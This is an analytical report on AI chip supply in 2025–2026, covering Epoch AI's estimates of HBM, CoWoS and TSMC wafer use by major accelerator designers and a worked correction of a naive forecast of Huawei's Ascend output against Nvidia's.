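Epoch estimates that in 2025 the four designers used about 90% of the world's HBM by value, 87% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, and about 10% of advanced logic wafers (3 nm and 5 nm). In 2024, they used 66% of the HBM and 7.1% of the advanced logic wafers.

| Designer | HBM, by value | CoWoS capacity | Advanced logic wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 59% | 7.4% |
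| Google | 8% | 13% | – |
| AMD | 7% | 9% | – |
| Amazon | 6% | about 7% | – |
| All four | about 90% | 87% | about 10% |

(Amazon's CoWoS share is the remainder after subtracting the others.)

Nearly all HBM and CoWoS capacity exists to make accelerators, so accelerator designers would have a large share even in a year of surplus. A high share therefore doesn't by itself prove that an input was scarce. Epoch AI says the remainder could reflect designers it doesn't track, unused capacity, stock held by suppliers or errors in its own estimates, so the remainder isn't a measure of idle capacity.

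The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year. Their share of HBM rose from 64% to 68% during 2024 to 97% by the last quarter of 2025, partly because Nvidia's newest Blackwell GPU carried 288 GB of it, compared with 80 GB on the H100, and because US export controls reduced Chinese purchases.

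The main bottleneck therefore probably moved from packaging to memory during 2025. The annual totals are more reliable than any one quarter, because a small timing error can move many chips from one quarter to the next. Epoch considers the first-quarter CoWoS figure fragile.

### Why Epoch has two figures for logic

A shorter analysis by Epoch AI puts the logic share at about 12% instead of 10%. The designers' wafer count is roughly the same in both calculations, but Epoch divided it by different totals.

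In the detailed methodology, Epoch assumes that a logic wafer is finished about 10 weeks before the designer sells the accelerator (it has also used 12 weeks). It compares these wafers with world supply in the quarter when TSMC finished them. Its quarterly estimates of world supply add up to 3.83 million wafers for 2025. In the shorter analysis, it applies a single 16-week lag to the whole year, so it compares 2025's accelerators with wafers from September 2024 to August 2025. Because supply was growing fast, the total for this earlier period is only 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers.

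Ten percent of 3.83 million is 383,000 wafers, which explains most of the difference of about 450,000 between that total and the 3.38 million from Epoch's shorter method. Some of the rest may come from different assumptions about Nvidia's half-built chips. In the shorter analysis, Epoch assumes that half of them had entered packaging, and in the methodology it assumes 70%. An unpackaged chip costs less, so the same inventory value represents more chips and more logic wafers under the 50% assumption.

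The same shift raises the HBM and CoWoS shares. The shorter analysis puts both at "over 90%" because it uses smaller totals for them too. For logic, the 10% figure is the better of the two because it measures the lag from the finished wafer, and TSMC records revenue when it ships a wafer.

### Phones, computers and allocation

On either estimate, about nine out of ten advanced wafers in 2025 were used for something other than these accelerators. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four designers together. Converting all of that year's advanced wafers into accelerators would have given an upper limit about ten times the actual figure. That limit is correct but too high to be useful, so a forecast needs an estimate of how TSMC will divide its wafers between customers.

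This matters more in 2026 because the new accelerators are moving to the node that phones use. The H100 and Blackwell were made on the 5 nm family. Rubin, Google's recent TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use versions of TSMC's 3 nm process, as do the processors and many of the networking chips that go with them. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips of all these kinds will take just under 60% of 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

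SemiAnalysis's percentages aren't directly comparable with Epoch's 10%, because SemiAnalysis counts processors and networking chips as well as accelerators and leaves out the 5 nm wafers that Epoch includes. Even so, AI's share is clearly rising. If total 3 nm capacity stayed level, a rise from 60% to 86% would give AI chips 43% more wafers. A forecaster who looked only at new factories would miss that growth.

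Accelerator designers can afford this shift. Epoch estimates that the four designers spent $52.1 billion on components in 2025, of which $7.0 billion (13%) went on logic wafers and 60% on HBM. A 20% rise in wafer prices would therefore raise the component cost of an accelerator by less than 3%. It would raise the cost of a phone processor by a larger percentage, because a phone processor has no HBM or CoWoS.

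High memory prices are making phones more expensive, and Chiam and colleagues expected phone makers' orders to fall by more than 10% in 2026, which would free some wafers for accelerators. Some phone processors are also moving to 2 nm. The supply of 3 nm accelerators therefore depends partly on phone sales, which few forecasts of AI hardware include.

Customers' orders are a poor guide to allocation. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C. C. Wei said that customers each tried to tell him the truth about their needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth", because every customer is aggressive. TSMC estimates total demand itself and checks the progress of its customers' data centers. Adding up the orders that designers report will therefore tend to overstate what they receive. Wei also said that TSMC was working with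 customers to balance wafers among general-purpose processors, GPUs and custom accelerators, so the split within AI is also a choice.

Customers outside the top two can gain from such choices. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Amazon's chip division had recently obtained more 3 nm wafers.

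### Whether wafers are now the tight input

Evidence from 2026 indicates that 3 nm wafers have become scarce for AI chips, which they mostly were not in 2025. In March, Chiam and colleagues called them the dominant bottleneck and expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above 100% of rated capacity in the second half of the year. TSMC had little room to install more machines because clean factory space takes years to build. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) described bottlenecks in 3 nm and 2 nm wafers and in advanced packaging.

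TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) cites supply-chain sources who said that by June TSMC had raised its 3 nm capacity to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month and still could not meet demand. That is 480,000 to 525,000 wafers a quarter, near the bottom of the range that TSMC's revenue implies for the third quarter. TechNode also reported plans to raise 3 nm prices by up to 15%, which would help explain why revenue grew faster than wafers.

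TSMC executives have made conflicting statements about packaging capacity. Wei said in July that packaging was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth". In August Jun He, TSMC's vice president in charge of advanced packaging, said that capacity had not fully met demand but was getting very close, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 5.5-Reticle CoWoS Reportedly Tops 99% Yield* (2026). Both had a reason for their emphasis, since Wei was answering a question about Intel's rival packaging technology, which he welcomed as relief for TSMC's customers, and Jun He was speaking at an industry event about his own division's progress.

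By September Chen reported that 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all in short supply. The worked example suggests why 3 nm and CoWoS could be scarce together. If 60% of 165,000 wafers a month at 3 nm became two-die accelerators, TSMC would need about 142,000 CoWoS wafers a month, not far from its target of 125,000. The real mix is different, because some 3 nm wafers become processors and switches, while Blackwell uses CoWoS but no 3 nm wafers. With 3 nm and CoWoS capacity so close to balance, a modest change in customers' orders could make either one the limit on accelerator output.

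TSMC also plans wafer and packaging capacity together. Chiam and colleagues point out that it has no reason to build packaging lines for dies it can't make, so it accounts for the 3 nm shortage when deciding how much CoWoS capacity to build. Spare packaging capacity in late 2026 would therefore be a sign of too few wafers rather than weak demand.

Memory may already limit the supply of AI chips, or may be the next thing to do so. Jun He named memory and package substrates as the bottlenecks. Memory makers could in principle switch from ordinary memory to HBM, but Chiam and colleagues say HBM takes roughly three times as many wafers per bit. They estimate that a 25% fall in sales of consumer devices would free ordinary memory equal to nearly 80% of 2026's HBM demand, but that the same wafers would cover only about a quarter of that demand if used to make HBM.

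A 2 nm shortage matters less for accelerators in 2026 because most of them are made at 3 nm. AMD's MI400 series is an exception, with compute dies on N2. TSMC expects its annual 2 nm capacity to more than double in 2027, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report with a partial transcript of the October earnings call.

The same transcript gives dates for new 3 nm factories. One in Tainan should start volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and another in Tainan in the first half of 2028. TSMC's second fab in Japan is also due in 2028. An accelerator takes about six months to finish after its wafer is started, so the first of these factories will add little to supply before late 2027. Until then, most growth in the supply of 3 nm accelerators has to come from converted 5 nm lines, higher output from existing machines, and wafers now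 used for phone chips.

### CoWoS capacity and yield

Estimates of CoWoS capacity have risen quickly, and those from the same month still disagree.

| Estimate | Date | CoWoS wafers a month, 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES | Mid-2025 | 88,000 at year-end | – |
| Epoch AI, from analysts' reports | 2026 | 90,000–110,000 at year-end | – |
| Zeng | March 2026 | 125,000 target | – |
| TrendForce | June 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | – |
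| Tom's Hardware | October 2026 | Over 106,000 | 227,000 target |
| Asianet Newsable | October 2026 | Over 130,000 | 200,000 |

The two October reports come from supply-chain sources. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* repeats industry estimates from TrendForce, and Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs* (2026) repeats the Taiwanese newspaper China Times. Neither says whether its 2026 figure is an average for the year or the level in December, and that difference could account for much of the gap. Capacity would grow 2.1-fold in 2027 on one report's figures and 1.5-fold on the other's, so a forecaster should take the starting point and the target from the same report.

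Forecasts made further ahead were less accurate. In mid-2025 DIGITIMES expected TSMC to reach 88,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, and thought a shortage was relatively unlikely. The estimates from October are 20% to 48% higher, and customers still faced a shortage. A forecast for 2028 could easily be off by as much.

TrendForce also relays an estimate that other packaging companies will add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, which would bring the industry's total close to 200,000 a month. It puts the gap between supply and demand at about 20% in June and 10% by the end of the year. Some Trainium chips and TPUs use Intel's packaging, so counts of CoWoS wafers leave them out.

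Larger packages could use up much of the added capacity. A CoWoS wafer fits about 14 of the packages in the worked example, but only about 9 packages that are 5.5 times the reticle limit. If TSMC doubled its CoWoS capacity and every customer moved to the larger size, the number of packages would rise by only about 29%, though each would hold more silicon.

Packaging yield is now the best-documented yield, though all the figures come from TSMC. Jun He said in August that yields on the 5.5-reticle package consistently exceeded 98% across several customers' AI products and reached 99% on some. In the worked example, using a packaging yield of 98% instead of 95% would add about 6,000 accelerators per 10,000 wafers. His figures may cover only assembly, and a package can still fail later tests for speed or power.

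Testing may now also limit output, and Epoch's formulas leave it out. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the H100 generation, and that Rubin could take up to seven times as long. Longer tests reduce the number of chips each machine can test, so output can stall even when wafers, packaging and memory are all available.

### How far agreement confirms the model

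Epoch compared its results with other analysts' estimates, and most of them are close.

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 49,000 | 45,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan, for Broadcom) |
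| Google's CoWoS wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 96,000 (JP Morgan, for Broadcom) |
| Nvidia's share of HBM, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| AMD's share of HBM, 2025 | 7% | 10% (TrendForce) |
| Google's share of HBM, 2025 | 8% | 9% (TrendForce) |
| Amazon's share of HBM, 2025 | 6% | 8% (TrendForce) |

The largest gap is for Google. JP Morgan's wafer count is for Broadcom, which helps Google develop and produce TPUs, and may include chips that Broadcom makes for Meta and others. Google also sells few TPUs as separate products, so there is no direct revenue figure to count them from.

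Agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they may not be independent. Epoch takes its year-end figures for CoWoS capacity from SemiWiki, and for 2025 also from TrendForce. It then uses SemiWiki's shares for Google and AMD and TrendForce's HBM shares as checks. JP Morgan doesn't publish its method, and its analysts may talk to the same suppliers as the others or read the same reports. If everyone's information traces back to a few people in Taiwan's supply chain, five matching numbers may amount to a single observation.

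The matches are still evidence against some mistakes. If Epoch had badly miscounted the packages on a CoWoS wafer, or double-counted Nvidia's inventory, its wafer totals would probably differ from JP Morgan's by more than a few percent. But the matches don't show that the shared assumptions are right. They also cover only packaging and memory, not die yield, so an error in the estimate of logic wafers used by accelerators could go unnoticed.

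Epoch lists several limits of its estimates. Designers report revenue by business segment, so Epoch infers unit sales from revenue using estimated prices and product mix. Die sizes and yields come mostly from outside estimates. Nvidia's $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026 ranged from loose memory to finished GPUs, and Epoch had to guess how far along the chips were. Epoch counts no inventory for Google or Amazon, so it probably understates what they used.

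Inventory also creates a gap between the number of chips a factory makes and the number a designer sells. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200 GPUs at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers once exports were approved. A projection based on wafers would include these GPUs in 2025 supply, while one based on sales would not.

Evidence from a company's accounts is stronger than another analyst's estimate because it comes from a different source. When the US restricted exports of Nvidia's H20, a GPU made for China, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch divided that by its estimate of what an H20 costs to make and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range others had reported. The dollar figure is Nvidia's own, so the match supports Epoch's estimate of component costs, unless the reported counts also came from dividing a write-off by an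 assumed cost.

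## Comparing Huawei's and Nvidia's output

Governments and investors often want to know how much AI computing power Huawei produces compared with Nvidia. This comparison is a good test of the whole method because it depends on every term in the supply identity. It also requires a common unit, because the two companies' chips differ so much in speed.

The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), a chip's rated computing power divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI compares chips by how fast they do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers (FP8). The H100 can do 1,979 trillion such operations a second, so a chip that does 1,000 trillion counts as about 0.5 H100e.

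### A forecast from a node name

A forecaster in a hurry might estimate Huawei's output for 2026 like this:

1. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. That makes 720,000 wafers a year.
2. Press reports call SMIC's N+3 process "5 nm", and Nvidia's Blackwell comes from TSMC's 5 nm family. The forecaster therefore treats a SMIC wafer like a TSMC wafer and expects about 19 large two-die accelerators from each, as in the earlier worked example. That makes 13.8 million accelerators.
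3. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the average Nvidia chip of 2026 is worth 3.9 H100e. Giving Huawei's chips the same performance makes 54 million H100e.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100e in 2026, so under this forecast Huawei would produce more than twice as much as Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei is 0.88 million, about one-sixtieth of the forecast.

### SMIC's wafers and who gets them

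The figure of 720,000 wafers is too high for 2026. Patel and colleagues gave 45,000 wafers a month for the end of 2025, 60,000 for 2026 and 80,000 for 2027, so SMIC was still expanding during the year. JP Morgan estimates an eight-month cycle for Ascend, which means the chips finished in 2026 came from wafers started between May 2025 and April 2026. Even if SMIC had reached 45,000 a month by May 2025, those twelve months would have supplied only about 550,000 wafers.

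Other estimates of SMIC's capacity are much lower. In February 2026, Nikkei's sources put China's output of advanced chips at less than 20,000 wafers a month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The bank UBS estimated 30,000 to 50,000 for 2025 and expected 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. The UBS figures may cover a different set of factories, though. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* takes them to include everything from 28 nm down, in which case SMIC's 7 nm-class lines are only part of the total.

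SMIC could also be short of working production lines even though it has bought the machines. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that some key equipment bought in advance might not go into production in 2026 because SMIC had not bought the supporting equipment. SMIC still expected to add about 40,000 12-inch wafers a month during the year, but much of that could be on older processes. Its record revenue doesn't settle how much advanced capacity it has either, because Zhao attributed most of the second-quarter surge in demand to parts such as power-management chips and optical components for AI data centers, according to Tom's Hardware.

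Huawei is also building its own fabs. Patel and colleagues relay reports that these could together outproduce SMIC in 2026, but Tom's Hardware describes the lines at two Huawei-linked companies as pilot and development lines. A 2026 forecast should probably leave them out.

Huawei's accelerators share SMIC's advanced wafers with Huawei's phone processors and other companies' chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's advanced capacity a more immediate constraint on China than its ability to design chips. Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor measures 137 mm², so about 459 fit on a wafer. At a yield of 70%, every 10 million of them take about 31,000 wafers, so 30 million phones a year would take 7,800 wafers a month. Cambricon's planned 300,000 Siyuan accelerators would take a further 400 to 1,600 a month, depending on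 their die size and how the company's reported 20% yield is interpreted.

In the main scenario of Patel and colleagues, Ascend chips need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. They wrote that this would produce millions of Ascend dies a month, which must be a mistake, because 20,000 wafers hold only about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, including defective ones. A few million good dies a year is plausible.

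### Dies that came from TSMC

Ascend shipments don't measure SMIC's output, because Huawei also had dies from TSMC. US export controls prohibited TSMC from supplying them, but Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7 nm wafers through a shell company, Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC.

They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them single-die 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 two-die 910Cs. Those shipments contain at most 2.2 million dies. If a fifth of packages failed, Huawei would have needed about 2.8 million. It could therefore have shipped every Ascend of both years without using any dies from SMIC.

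SMIC did make Ascend dies, and Patel and colleagues expected it to produce enough in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They thought many would go unused because Huawei lacked memory. Dividing 2025 shipments by SMIC's wafers would therefore reveal little about SMIC's actual yield. Comparing 2025 with 2026 is also risky, because Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out by about June 2026.

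### Smaller dies, higher yield

Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the two compute dies in each accelerator, from about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C to about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950, to improve yield now that SMIC has to supply far more of the logic.

The table shows the effect for several defect densities (D0). It uses the Poisson model, counts only fault-free dies, and applies the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes for Ascend chips. The usual formula gives 80 gross dies per wafer for the larger die and 143 for the smaller.

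| Assumed D0 (per cm²) | Yield of a 665 mm² die | Yield of a 400 mm² die | 910Cs per wafer | 950s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 67% | 16 | 38 |
| 0.2 | 26% | 45% | 8.5 | 26 |
| 0.3 | 14% | 30% | 4.4 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 14% | 1.2 | 7.7 |

SMIC doesn't publish its D0, so every row assumes a value. A D0 of 0.3 is close to the 0.28 derived earlier from the 910C's reported yield, counting salvaged dies, and to the 0.26 implied by an example in which Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Kirin phone processors work. The 950 is made on SMIC's newer N+3 process, which may have more defects than the 910C's process, so using the same row for both chips may make the 950 look better than it is.

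At a D0 of 0.3, a wafer supplies four times as many 950s as 910Cs. The gain in computing power is smaller because the 950 is slower. It is rated at 1,000 trillion FP8 operations a second, which makes it worth 0.51 H100e, while Epoch AI's totals imply about 0.79 for the 910C. A wafer of 950s is therefore worth 8.7 H100e at this defect density, compared with 3.4 for a wafer of 910Cs. Steps 2 and 3 of the hurried forecast gave a figure of about 75 for the same wafer.

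With 240,000 wafers and a D0 of 0.3, SMIC could supply enough dies for 4.1 million working Ascend 950s. Huawei will make far fewer in 2026 because it doesn't have enough memory.

### Why memory limits Huawei in 2026

Nearly all of the world's HBM comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, and since December 2024 US rules have barred them from selling the advanced kinds to China. Chinese companies stocked up before the rules took effect. Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks, including 7 million that Samsung delivered in the month between the announcement and enforcement.

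Epoch AI works out how much of this remained for 2026:

- It assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million, each holding 16 gigabytes.
- Huawei put four stacks in each of about 300,000 910Bs and eight in each of about 610,000 910Cs. With a packaging yield of 80%, that used up 7.6 million.
- The 2.8 million left are enough to assemble 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.
- Smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025, which leaves enough for another 150,000.

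These 430,000 chips are one of four parts of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. The last column of the table shows how the total of 0.88 million H100e is divided among them, using the ratings above.

| Chip | Where its memory comes from | Units, 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Chinese memory that is probably not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
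| Ascend 950DT | HBM made in China | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 0.88 million |

Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative. It treated any above-normal revenue at two Samsung distributors suspected of smuggling as sales of smuggled HBM, then converted that revenue into gigabytes at an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. The stockpile matters more for the total, since it supports well over a third of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Epoch AI expects it to run out during the year.

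Chinese HBM cannot yet replace it. SemiAnalysis estimates that the memory maker CXMT was putting only about 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI treats these as year-end figures and allows five months from wafer start to finished accelerator. Those two adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four, which is more than most disagreements about yield would change it.

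Newer reports on Chinese HBM make the estimate of 240,000 chips more likely to be too high than too low. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* put yields on CXMT's newest HBM at 20% to 30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In December, Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reported that only a fifth of CXMT's HBM3, an older generation, was usable. Epoch AI also assumes that a smaller company, XMC, supplies about an eighth of Huawei's Chinese HBM, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that XMC was producing any.

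### How the Ascend 950PR avoids HBM

Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same compute dies but different memory. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C. The 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second.

The slower version suits "prefill", the stage of running a language model in which the chip processes the user's whole request at once. Prefill takes a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip reads from memory. In the next stage, "decode", the model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each one, so slow memory delays decode much more. Huawei could save its scarce HBM for the 950DT by making a prefill chip with ordinary memory.

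Sources disagree about whether the 950PR uses HBM. Huawei calls its memory designs for both the 950PR and the 950DT HBM, according to Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), and so does Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI infers that the 950PR's memory is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, because its bandwidth is low and a picture appears to show it too far from the compute dies for HBM. The timing also supports this view, because Huawei was already making the 950PR in volume in early 2026, when CXMT was producing very little HBM. If Epoch AI is wrong, the 950PR competes with the 950DT for the same HBM supply, and half of the 1.5 million units are in doubt.

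Prices offer a partial check. Reuters' sources said in September that the 950DT's price had risen by 20% to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), because Chinese buyers were paying several times the normal price for HBM on the grey market. But the 950PR's price had also risen by about a third since January, more than the 910C's 22%, and a shortage of HBM alone would not explain that. Rising prices for ordinary memory and strong demand for any Chinese accelerator could help explain it, but so could a shortage of SMIC's wafers.

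Defect density (D0) determines how close SMIC's wafer supply is to limiting Huawei's output. If Huawei had no TSMC dies left, Epoch AI's 1.5 million units would take about 4,500 SMIC wafers a month at a D0 of 0.1, 13,400 at 0.3 and 43,000 at 0.5. Adding phones and Cambricon brings the total at 0.3 to roughly 22,000 a month. SMIC could easily supply that if it has 45,000 or more, as Patel and colleagues think, but not if Nikkei's figure of under 20,000 is right. These differences probably explain most of the disagreement between Epoch AI, which considers HBM the bottleneck, and Liang and Li, who emphasize wafers.

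### Density explains only part of the performance gap

Epoch AI gives 224 million logic transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia's Rubin uses. That is about twice the density of N+3, but the chips differ far more in performance. On 4-bit arithmetic (FP4), which chips increasingly use to run trained models, the Ascend 950 can do 2,000 trillion operations a second, Nvidia's B300 13,500 trillion and Rubin 35,000 trillion.

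The B300 is the top version of Blackwell, so it is made on a process in TSMC's N5 family, which is only about 1.2 times as dense as N+3. Both Nvidia chips also have two dies near the reticle limit, so they have about twice as much compute silicon as the 950.

| | Nvidia B300 ÷ Ascend 950 | Nvidia Rubin ÷ Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Area of compute dies | 2.1 | 2.1 |
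| Everything else | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| FP4 performance | 6.75 | 17.5 |

"Everything else" is what remains after dividing the performance gap by the other two factors. It includes clock speed, power, the design of the arithmetic units and the share of each die they occupy. Nvidia moved Rubin's connections to other chips onto separate dies, which left more room for arithmetic, while Huawei left less room in the 950 by using some area for circuits that make the chip easier to program. The remainder also includes errors in the density figures, because neither company fills its dies to the library's limit.

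A forecaster who adjusted only for density would still overestimate the 950 relative to the B300 by a factor of more than five. Power and die area also depend partly on the manufacturing process, so "everything else" reflects more than Nvidia's design skill.

### The corrected forecast

The table applies the corrections to the hurried forecast one at a time. The first five rows keep Nvidia's average performance of 3.9 H100e per chip.

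| Correction | Accelerators | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried forecast: 720,000 wafers, TSMC-like yield | 13.8 million | 54 million |
| Only wafers started in time for 2026 (550,000) | 10.5 million | 41 million |
| Only Ascend's share of the wafers (240,000) | 4.6 million | 18 million |
| The 950's die size, a D0 of 0.3 and 80% packaging yield | 4.1 million | 16 million |
| Memory supply, as estimated by Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
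| Huawei's actual performance per chip | 1.5 million | 0.88 million |

Performance per chip is the largest correction, a factor of 6.6. Memory accounts for a factor of 2.8 and the division of wafers between products for 2.3. Yield has the smallest factor, 1.1, because Huawei made its dies smaller to raise it. With 665 mm² dies at the same defect density, 240,000 wafers would have supplied about 1 million accelerators instead of 4.1 million. Much of the effect of SMIC's defects therefore appears in the last row, as smaller and slower chips.

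Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei at about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million units but less than 4% of its computing power. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, Huawei reaches only 6% of Nvidia's computing power. The unit count matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This is weak confirmation, because half of the Huawei units in Epoch AI's estimate are 950PRs, and Epoch AI took that count from a report of Huawei's own shipping plans.

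### What H100-equivalents leave out

The H100e measures only peak arithmetic speed, which depends on the number format. The 910C has no native support for 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8), so Epoch AI compares its speed on 16-bit numbers with the H100's. Tom's Hardware reports that the 950PR performs somewhere between an H100 and the later H200, about twice Epoch AI's rating. The ratings probably differ because the 950PR's speed on 4-bit floating-point numbers (FP4), 2,000 trillion operations a second, almost equals the H100's speed on FP8. The H100 generation doesn't support FP4, so the two chips can't be compared directly in that format.

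Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic. An H100 has 3.35 terabytes per second of bandwidth, and a 950DT has 4. Measured by bandwidth, Epoch AI's mix of 1.5 million Ascends equals about 1.15 million H100s, or roughly 5% of Nvidia's output for the year. Bandwidth is the more useful measure for decode, where it often limits speed.

Software widens the gap further. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, although its rating is 79% of the H100's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Poor software can also keep Nvidia's own machines well below their ratings. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which two programs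 for running models got 1,920 and 9,228 tokens (words or parts of words) a second from each GPU in the same type of rack.

Networking is harder to judge. Huawei makes up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascends, where an Nvidia rack joins 72 GPUs, but it draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's comparable system. A newer design joins 8,192 chips. Huawei says each of them has a bandwidth of about 1 terabyte a second in each direction, compared with 0.9 for Blackwell. But all 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack can send at full speed to any other GPU at once, while traffic between distant chips in Huawei's system has to share links. Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much this slows the system down.

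ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines the H100e the same way and cautions against relying on peak operations alone. But these adjustments matter little for total output, where the gap is 25-fold. If every Ascend were as effective as its bandwidth suggests, Huawei's share would rise by only a percentage point or two.

### Newer counts

In late September, after Huawei had announced a faster schedule for its next chips, Somala and Bye kept the estimate of a 25-fold gap in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026). Market data published since then allow two checks on the unit counts behind that estimate.

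In October the research firm IDC reported that Huawei had shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), a Russian news report. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, 62% more than in the first. That is possible, since the 950DT was due in the fourth quarter, but it would depend on the HBM whose yields have disappointed. A range of 1.2 to 1.5 million seems safer.

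IDC's figures also show that unit counts can mislead. Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators to China in the same six months, so it looks almost level with Huawei there, but Nvidia is not allowed to sell its best chips in China. Cambricon's 5% share comes to about 100,000 chips, below the 131,000 estimated earlier from its revenue, so its newer chips have probably sold for more than the old ones.

Epoch AI may have undercounted Nvidia. DIGITIMES Research expects Nvidia's sales to grow by 11.7% in 2027, to 33.1% of a total of 26 million AI accelerators, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追*. That implies Nvidia sales of about 7.7 million chips in 2026. If those chips averaged 3.9 H100e each, as in Epoch AI's estimate, Huawei's share would fall below 3%. But DIGITIMES may count cheaper GPUs that Epoch AI leaves out. If so, the average would be lower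 and Huawei's share would barely change.

Neither company's output measures how much computing power China has. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated in October that China has access to about 4.6 million H100e and will have 8.8 million in 2027, with about 65% from US-designed chips. The total includes smuggled chips and computing rented abroad. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China.

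### Forecasts that look more optimistic

Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if all of SMIC's advanced capacity went to Ascend and every die had HBM to go with it. This requires only a modest yield, since making 5 million 910Cs from 720,000 wafers with an 80% packaging yield needs about 22% of the dies to work, which implies a D0 of 0.23. The optimistic assumption is that SMIC would stop making phone processors and chips for other companies. Even then, 5 million 910Cs would equal about 4 million H100e, or a sixth of Nvidia's output.

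Patel and colleagues forecast about 300,000 Ascends for 2026, a fifth of Epoch AI's figure, if Huawei got no more foreign HBM. The two forecasts nearly agree about Chinese HBM, which supports 250,000 to 300,000 chips in one and 240,000 in the other. Their totals differ because Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stockpile to be gone by the end of 2025 and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei later built the 950PR around slower memory.

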